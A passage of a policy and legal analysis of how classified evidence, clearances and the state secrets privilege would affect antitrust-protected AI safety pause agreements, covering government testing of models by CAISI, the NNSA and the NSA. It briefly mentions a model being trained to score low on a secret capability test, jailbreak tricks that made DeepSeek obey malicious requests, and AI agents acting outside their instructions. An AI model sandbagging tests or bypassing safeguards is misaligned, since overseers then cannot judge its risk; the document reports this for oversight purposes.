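| Defense industry, average of all cases | 197 | 243 |
| Defense industry, fastest 90 percent, late 2025 | 156 | 227 |
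| Whole government, fastest 90 percent | 92 | 205 |
| Investigation stage only, fastest 90 percent | 44 | 57 |

By most of these measures, a 90-day pause would end before a newly nominated employee received a clearance. Officials can grant interim access sooner, but a laboratory that wanted to join a classified agreement would do better to already have cleared staff.

### Special access programs

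Agency heads can put their most sensitive work into a special access program, which has its own list of approved people and stricter rules for storage and discussion. A Top Secret clearance alone is not enough to get access. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows these programs only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules would not protect it well enough. Officials may refuse to acknowledge that a program exists.

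The A-12 was a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that it was on track. Weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract's ceiling price. A Navy inquiry that autumn found that program officials had seen warning signs and not passed them on. Optimism and ambition explain much of this, and unclassified programs go wrong in the same way. But the small number of people with access probably made it easier to keep the bad news from Cheney.

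A sponsor could put a safety agreement into such a program too. It would still have to admit someone from the Justice Department, since the Attorney General must approve any agreement under Section 708, but it could admit very few of the department's staff. If only one antitrust lawyer in the office had access, that lawyer could not ask a colleague whether the companies' explanation made sense.

### Foreign owners

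A company under foreign ownership, control or influence cannot get a facility clearance until the government has dealt with the risk. A 2014 rule requires the Department of Defense to evaluate the foreign connection and then reduce or remove its effect. For a small foreign shareholder with no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government may require it to transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens. A Special Security Agreement is less restrictive. It lets the owner keep representation on the board, while cleared outside directors oversee the classified work. The company may then need a separate national interest determination before it can access the most sensitive secrets. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2023) proposed changes to the guidance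 on these determinations.

These rules would affect AI companies unevenly. Cohere, whose co-founder Aidan Gomez objected to a few companies setting the rules under a waiver, is Canadian. It would need an American subsidiary or an agreement between the two governments before it could read the evidence for a pause that affected it. American laboratories raise a great deal of money, some of it from foreign government funds, and a large new investor can reopen the question of foreign ownership. Cleared companies already find the reporting rules hard to meet. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which oversees the classification system, an industry representative asked for more than the current 30 days to report changes in foreign ownership.

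The rules exist for good reason, since a foreign government could use an investment to learn what American intelligence knows about its weapons. But they restrict access to the evidence on grounds unrelated to competition or to how dangerous a company's models are.

### What an uncleared chief executive may hear

Rank does not entitle anyone to classified information. Chief executives and directors must follow the same rules as their staff, and an employee who passes a secret to an uncleared boss commits a security violation and possibly a crime.

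Some executives must hold clearances. Holland & Knight's *Final Rule Revises National Industrial Security Program*, a law firm's summary of a 2018 rule, lists the senior management official, the facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats, among others. NRC's *Key personnel*, a parallel rule for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensees, requires the senior manager and the security officer to be cleared to the same level as the company. The company may exclude other key officials from classified information if its board formally affirms this. In a small contractor, the senior management official is usually the chief executive. A large company can put its classified work into a subsidiary, clear the person who runs it, and exclude the parent company's leaders from classified information.

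Under the standard wording in federal regulations (eCFR), the company affirms that an excluded person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" its classified contracts. A company can easily affirm this of a chief executive who leaves defense work to others, but doing so is much harder if the secret concerns the company's main product and the chief executive has to decide whether to release that product.

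Suppose government testers show a laboratory's head of security, who has a clearance, that a new model would help someone build a weapon. The head of security can recommend a 90-day delay to the board but cannot explain why unless the government writes an unclassified version of the findings. The directors would have to give up revenue without seeing the evidence. Corporate law generally allows this, because directors may rely in good faith on their officers' advice. A company could also form a committee of cleared directors, as companies under a Special Security Agreement already do. Its antitrust lawyers would need clearances too, because they could not tell engineers whether a step fell within an agreement they had never read.

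### The Enduring Security Framework

Security agencies have found ways to discuss secrets with groups of competing companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's own, set up one such forum, the Enduring Security Framework, with the Department of Homeland Security in 2008 and 2009. The forum's anniversary booklet, Enduring Security Framework (2024), describes three levels. Chief executives set its aims with the deputy secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. Chief technology officers supervise the work with the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. Panels of specialists from companies and agencies do the work. The first members came from the defense and information technology industries, and communications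 companies joined in 2021.

The framework's early success concerned the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. In 2010 and 2011 the members planned a defense against attacks that could make a machine permanently useless. Anne Neuberger, the framework's first chief, writes in the booklet that the effort protected millions of computers across "chipset, software, and hardware". The booklet celebrates the program, and outsiders have little to check her claim against. But the problem did suit the forum, since chip makers, computer makers and software companies each controlled part of the solution. NPR reported in 2012 that the government had brought in executives for classified briefings on one-day Top Secret clearances, so officials can clear a particular person much faster than the figures for ordinary applicants suggest.

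The framework published nothing under its own name for more than a decade, until a May 2021 paper on threats to 5G mobile networks. Later papers covered software supply chains, secure sign-on and open-source software, and the latest one listed among NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* is a July 2024 paper on technical standards. The papers offer voluntary advice, which resembles the threat sharing that antitrust enforcers accepted in 2014. None of them contains anything like an agreement to withhold a product.

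The framework's legal protection was also narrow. It let rival companies meet officials in private, but it did not protect what they agreed there from antitrust law. According to NSA's *Enduring Security Framework*, the framework operated under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a Homeland Security body. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public. The Department of Homeland Security (2006) exempted the council because it thought public meetings would reveal weaknesses in infrastructure to people planning attacks. The council's charter, which the department renewed in 2022, also had a provision on sharing classified information, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023).

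Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025 as part of a broader effort to streamline its operations, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* reports that the same order ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. CISA's archived *Cross-Sector Working Groups* lists nine meetings of the framework's working group from April 2022 onward, the last on December 5, 2024. Some companies became more cautious without the council. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings.

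The department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. It is also exempt from the open-meeting law, according to CyberScoop, and will run for two years unless the Secretary extends it. Before the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described protection from antitrust liability as one of the biggest unresolved issues. FDD, a Washington research institute, says the new body keeps the old one's legal protections, but these did not include an antitrust exemption. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say over who belongs. FDD thinks this could make the body quicker to respond, but it could also let the government favor some competitors over others.

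It is unclear whether the framework has resumed its meetings under the new body. The NSA's website still describes it as working under the abolished council. The forum had run for sixteen years, but it depended on a legal basis that one cabinet secretary could remove.

### The A-12 contract

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth bomber, under a fixed-price contract worth $4.8 billion. The aircraft was too heavy, and the companies fell behind schedule and said they could not absorb the extra cost. On January 7, 1991, the Navy terminated the contract for default, meaning that it held the companies at fault, and demanded back about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted. If it had ended the contract for its own convenience, it would have owed them money.

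The companies sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. They argued, among other things, that the government had known how to solve their problems and had not told them. The Air Force already had two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, which other companies had built. Under the superior knowledge doctrine, the government's failure to share vital information that a contractor cannot get elsewhere may excuse the contractor's default.

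To prove this, the companies had to find out what the Air Force knew, which was among the military's most closely guarded secrets. Some secrets leaked during the exchange of evidence before trial, and the acting Secretary of the Air Force warned that further inquiry would expose more. The judge ended the inquiry and later held that a court could not decide the claim. The trial court awarded the companies $1.2 billion on another ground, but an appeals court reversed that. After more trials, the courts upheld the Navy's termination in 2007 and 2009. The companies therefore owed the $1.35 billion, plus interest that had more than doubled the debt, although nobody had decided whether the government had withheld what they needed.

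### The state secrets privilege

The government stopped the inquiry by using the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether the danger is real, if possible without seeing the secret. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, even in a lawsuit between private companies.

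*Reynolds* also shows why judges might be skeptical. A bomber carrying secret equipment had crashed in 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. After the government declassified it, a daughter of one of the engineers obtained a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and had little to do with the secret equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that details of the aircraft and its mission could have been sensitive at the time. That is possible, but the report would also have embarrassed the Air Force, and the judges in 1953 could not tell the two motives apart.

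### The ruling of 2011

The Supreme Court decided *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* unanimously in May 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if deciding a plausible superior-knowledge defense would expose state secrets, "neither party can obtain judicial relief". The government therefore could not enforce its claim against the companies, and the companies could not collect on their own claim because it depended on the same question.

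The Court left both sides where they had been on the day they sued. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but lost their claim for $1.2 billion more. Scalia compared the case to an illegal bargain, which courts refuse to enforce for either party. He reasoned that the Navy and its contractors had both known the work was secret and had accepted the risk that no court could settle a dispute about it.

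The Court returned the question of whether the government had to share such secret knowledge to the lower court. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, settled with the Navy in January 2014 for about $400 million in aircraft and credits toward a ship. The Navy recovered less than a third of its original demand, and the public never learned whether better information would have saved the aircraft.

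### An antitrust defense that depends on secret proof

Suppose three laboratories hold back a model under an agreement with classified terms, and a software company that had built its product around the model sues them for limiting output. The plaintiff could prove most of its case without secrets by showing that the model was never released and obtaining the laboratories' ordinary messages about the delay. Section 708 would then require the laboratories to prove the antitrust defense. They might need to show that the agreement covered this model, that its test score was above a classified threshold, and that they resumed work when the terms required it.

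If the government claimed the privilege over that material, the usual rule from *Reynolds* would remove it from the case, and the trial would continue without it. The laboratories would lose the defense for lack of proof and could have to pay triple damages for doing what two government officials had approved. A careful general counsel would see this risk before signing, and it could make a classified approval worth much less than a public one.

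Some courts instead dismiss a lawsuit if the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defense. Scalia himself applied this reasoning as an appeals judge in *Molerio v. FBI* (1984). A rejected applicant for an FBI job had sued, and the bureau's reason for rejecting him was secret. The judges reviewed the reason privately, found it lawful, and ruled for the bureau because a trial without it would have been unfair. Courts have also dismissed suits between private parties. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, relatives sued the makers of the ship's defenses, including General Dynamics. Two appeals courts upheld dismissals in the early 1990s because the relatives could not prove a defect without secret information about how the weapons worked.

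If a court took this approach to the three laboratories, the software company would lose without learning whether the laboratories had kept to the agreement. The laboratories would have something close to immunity, although Congress gave them only a defense. They might even be safer if they had broken the terms, since nobody could prove it in court.

Much would depend on how strong the secret defense had to be. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2007 that the defense must actually succeed on the evidence, so a judge has to examine the secret material. The Supreme Court required only a plausible defense in the A-12 case. Laboratories that had exceeded their agreement should not be able to get a case dismissed under the appeals court's standard, but they might well be able to under the Supreme Court's. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court left open the question of when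 dismissal is proper.

### Where the comparison with the A-12 is weak

The Court based its A-12 ruling on its power to create remedies in government contract disputes and limited the ruling to those disputes. An antitrust plaintiff sues under a statute and usually has no contract with the government. The Navy's contractors knew they were taking on secret work, but the software company accepted no such risk, so the Court's main fairness argument does not apply to the company.

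The A-12 result was also a stalemate only because each side wanted money from the other. The software company wants damages, but the laboratories want only to be left alone, so the laboratories would win outright if a court left those parties where they stood.

The laboratories would also know more than the contractors did. General Dynamics was seeking facts that the Air Force had never shared with it. A laboratory would know what it had agreed to and what it had done, and could prove much of its conduct from ordinary business records. It would be in serious difficulty only if the terms themselves were classified. Even then, the existence of the agreement would not be secret, because the Attorney General's finding under Section 708 is public. In a special access program, even the existence of an agreement can be secret.

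The government was a party in the A-12 case and stood to lose money by claiming the state secrets privilege. In a suit between private companies, it could intervene to claim the privilege and would owe nothing, whoever won. Since 2009, Justice Department policy has required the Attorney General to approve each claim that a department head makes. If the Pentagon had sponsored the agreement, the same two officials who approved it under Section 708 would decide whether to claim that the evidence was too secret for a trial, even though a trial might embarrass them. A judge would review their claim, but with the deference that the Air Force received in 1953.

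## Government tests of AI models for nuclear and cyber dangers

Classified terms would make a safety agreement harder to defend in court, so they are worth accepting only if the certifier needs secret evidence, and that need depends on the danger. Only people who know government secrets can fully test whether an AI model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Many others, including AI companies and a British government institute that publishes its results, can test whether a model can break into computers. In 2026 the White House nevertheless gave the NSA the lead role in judging how dangerous American models' hacking abilities are, and it made the test classified.

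### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which does not depend on the President's order on classified information. It covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike an ordinary secret, which an official has to decide to classify, Restricted Data is secret as soon as someone produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so on a literal reading it also covers the work of a private person who has never seen a government document.

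The Justice Department relied on that reading in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and worked from public sources, interviews and factory visits. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can keep a private person's own conclusions secret.

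The same question arises with AI models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of public text, which a model might combine much as Morland did. If the result were correct, it would be Restricted Data under a literal reading of the Act, and a company without clearances would have it on its servers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys laws that the government might use to control who creates and distributes advanced models. It includes the Act, but rates that use of it as somewhat unlikely without new legislation.

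The Act also limits what a company can learn about its own model. If scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory question the model and compare its answers with what they know, a detailed report would tell the company which answers were right. That would confirm secrets to people not allowed to know them. Even marking an answer wrong would reveal something, so the scientists can pass on only a general verdict. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's published report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that the government's nuclear experts gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, and that it did not publish the results.

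Under a pause agreement, a laboratory might have to withhold its main product because of a verdict it could not check. Its rivals would also have to stop, and they would know even less about the verdict. The certifier could ask the scientists how they reached it, but only if it had staff with access to Restricted Data.

### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

Those experts work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. By August 2025, the agency had worked with Anthropic for more than a year on ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic said it partnered with the agency because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty evaluating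 the risk alone, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

The partners also built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs. The developers then tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts, which they generated artificially to protect users' privacy, FedScoop reports. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary testing. It also began running the classifier on real conversations with Claude and said that early data looked good.

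An accuracy of 96 percent on 300 prompts means about a dozen mistakes. The figure does not separate missed dangers from false alarms. Very few people who ask Claude about nuclear physics want a weapon, so even a low rate of false alarms could flag many more students and engineers than people seeking one.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise security theater. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies. According to the institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The objection is fair, but Morland's article suggests that keeping secrets out of the training data may not be enough. Anthropic also cannot settle the point on its own, since only someone who knows the secrets can tell how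 close the model has come to them. Khlaaf's argument is a good reason to doubt the classifier, but it makes the government's tests more important.

The list of warning signs matters more for certification than the accuracy figure, because it let people who knew the secrets help a company without revealing them. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Antitrust law is unlikely to prevent this, because no company has to hold back a product.

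The NNSA's role also weakens the case for a Pentagon certifier. The Energy Department manages Restricted Data and runs the weapons laboratories, and it has already sponsored an agreement under Section 708. If a pause were based on a nuclear danger, the Energy Secretary would have at least as much access to the evidence as any defense official.

### CAISI and its agreements with the laboratories

At the start of 2026, the government's main body for testing AI models for cyber dangers was a civilian one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests models for hacking ability and for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to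 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and renegotiated those agreements to match the new administration's priorities. All the agreements let CAISI staff test models before and after release. By May, they had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses. Participation is voluntary, and Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026) reports that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to sign.

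Security agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. When NIST announced the group in November 2024, its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from these agencies may join evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI, a civilian office, had access to unreleased models from most of the leading developers and regular help from people with security clearances.

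The NSA did not have a clear lead in access to the models. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), both the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic was holding it back because of its hacking ability. CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts said that they had obtained the model through the AI Security Institute, a body in the government's science department, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). British intelligence officials were relying on a civilian tester for access, the reverse of the arrangement assumed in the case for a security certifier.

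### The order to stop publishing

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. It published another evaluation of a DeepSeek model in May 2026. CAISI can test these models without permission because anyone can download them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but little about the American models that a pause agreement would cover.

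In June, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. The article relies on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the instruction as part of a dispute over who should judge models. The Washington Post had already reported in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). OpenAI spoke in support of CAISI, which suggests that at least one developer preferred a civilian tester.

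Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had warned businesses away from unsafe products.

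By October the center was publishing again under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the President told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Together with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices were guidance for developers and contained no test results for particular models.

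### The NSA's formal role

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting several officials, the NSA's director decides which models qualify. NIST, which includes CAISI, advises on the system's design, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on that decision.

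A developer may ask the government whether its model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for AI models, so the NSA can call a model dangerous but cannot use the order to delay its release. The order also gives nobody the power to protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The NSA has become an official judge of the danger, but a certifier must answer other questions after that one.

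The label may still affect a company that never asked for it. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, objected that the NSA applies the label through a test that companies cannot see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). His objection holds for models that anyone can buy and test. For an unreleased model, the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation, so a developer has more choice than he implies. But developers do face pressure to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability.

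The public knows very little about how the system works. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Five weeks later it had still not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The program also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is odd if the aim is to find the most dangerous models, because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after release.

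There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that an adversary could use it to work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to score low. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. She also objects that even a developer's own engineers may not learn the result without clearances. The auditor could still examine the program under its own legal powers, but nobody has to tell Congress or the public how often the NSA applies the label or whether it treats rival companies alike.

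The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a different weakness. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. The paper proposes using nonprofit research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, since they already have cleared staff and secure buildings and take no money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still decide which models pass. This would improve on the Pentagon's 1981 telephone study, which relied on AT&T. But the centers are funded largely by government contracts, many of them from the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

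The NSA also wants the models for its own use. On August 27 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. Defense One also cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A presidential memorandum of June 5 told security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that uses a model to break into foreign networks understands the danger, but it also has a reason to want that ability developed further.

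### What anyone can read about hacking ability

Much of the evidence that the NSA collects in secret has a public counterpart. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, although it was not releasing the model to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had solved every problem the company used from Cybench, a public collection of hacking exercises, so the company could no longer learn much from testing the model on them.

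The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and published the results the same month. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The institute warned that its test network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could take over a well-defended network.

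These figures would be very useful to a certifier. The hypothetical laboratories that wanted to hold back any model able to break into well-defended networks could write a threshold in similar terms, which customers, rivals and courts could read. The laboratories would still have to agree on what "well-defended" means. The NSA knows more about this because it sees how real attackers behave and what military networks can withstand. A certifier could use that knowledge to choose a sensible threshold and then publish it. The NNSA did something similar for Anthropic with its list of warning signs.

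### The encryption warning of December 2026

The hardest cyber findings to publish concern weaknesses that the companies' models help discover. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

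Outsiders could not easily tell how worried to be. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An official would not name the companies, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agencies' statements are compatible, since a weakness can be serious for military secrets that must be kept for decades and harmless to a shopper today, but outsiders cannot check that this is what the agencies meant. On December 3 the White House said that its task force and companies in its AI accord had reiterated the reassuring assessment, according to CNA. The companies may well have been right, though some of them may also have made the discoveries.

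By contrast, Anthropic had published its own research a few days earlier suggesting possible attacks on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Before publishing, it showed the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. It said the work had no practical consequences for current systems. Other experts could then examine the mathematics and criticize the announcement, and some did. The official quoted by the Journal said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

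Secrecy is easier to defend for the undisclosed discovery, because attackers could use it before operators have replaced their software. But the evidence came from the companies, not government spies. A certifier considering a pause on models that find such weaknesses could get the basic facts from the laboratories under a confidentiality agreement. It would need cryptographers to judge those facts, and NIST, which writes the civilian encryption standards, employs some of the government's best cryptographers. The NSA would have to supply the remaining information, such as which foreign services already know of the weakness and what encrypted traffic they have collected.

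### Which findings need a clearance, and whether civilians could hold it

Classified access matters for some of a certifier's factual questions and hardly at all for others.

| Question for the certifier | Who can answer it | Need for classified access |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model help someone design a nuclear weapon? | NNSA and the weapons laboratories | Yes, to Restricted Data |
| Can the model break into test networks? | Companies, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute | No |
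| Can it do more than foreign hackers already can? | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Yes, for a full answer |
| Has it found a weakness in encryption now in use? | The company, NIST, the NSA | Partly, and mostly until operators upgrade |
| How close are foreign laboratories? | Anyone for released models, intelligence agencies for the rest | Only for unreleased models |

Some entries in the table require classified access, but none requires the certifier to be a security agency. Officials at Commerce or Justice can hold clearances, CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing, and the experts on its task force can share their agencies' knowledge. A civilian certifier with perhaps a few dozen cleared staff, including some who understand nuclear weapons and cryptography, could examine nearly everything in the table.

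A civilian certifier would depend on other agencies' cooperation. An agency that holds a secret can decide that the certifier has no need to know it. The NSA could also send a conclusion without the evidence, which would put the certifier in much the same position as the Attorney General who received the Pentagon's letter about AT&T in 1953. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the NSA and the NNSA to give a certifier the underlying results when a safety agreement relies on them, and to let the certifier's staff question the testers.

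CAISI is currently too weak to take on the job. It has no permanent basis in law. Its director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had to leave four days after he started, reportedly because White House officials disliked his Anthropic ties. Two months later, they ordered it to stop publishing. A company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on approval from an office the White House can overrule so easily. The Antitrust Division has firmer legal footing and would be a safer place for cleared staff, but it would have to hire or borrow people who can tell a sound test of an AI model from a poor one.

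## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safety limits

The Commerce Department's testing center may be weak, but its operations do not depend on the models it tests, while the Pentagon's increasingly do. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how defense officials treat a laboratory that limits its own product for safety reasons, though it did not involve antitrust law or agreements between competitors.

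### The contract and the two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the written terms, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a prohibited use.

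In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses", and on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, which is something a developer knows more about than its customers. His objection to surveillance was partly technical too, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a view about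 what the law should be, on which an AI company has no special authority, although sellers may normally refuse to supply something for a purpose they object to.

The Pentagon argued that the law and an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the military uses its tools. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, a requirement that would make operations hard to plan.

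Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the most reasonable argument for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason not to buy Claude. Amodei did not contest the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and repeatedly offered to help it switch. He wrote on February 26 that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

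### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had not raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat relied on the Act's compulsory powers, which are separate from the voluntary agreements under Section 708. Hegseth never carried it out, so no court has decided whether the Act permits such an order.

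At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

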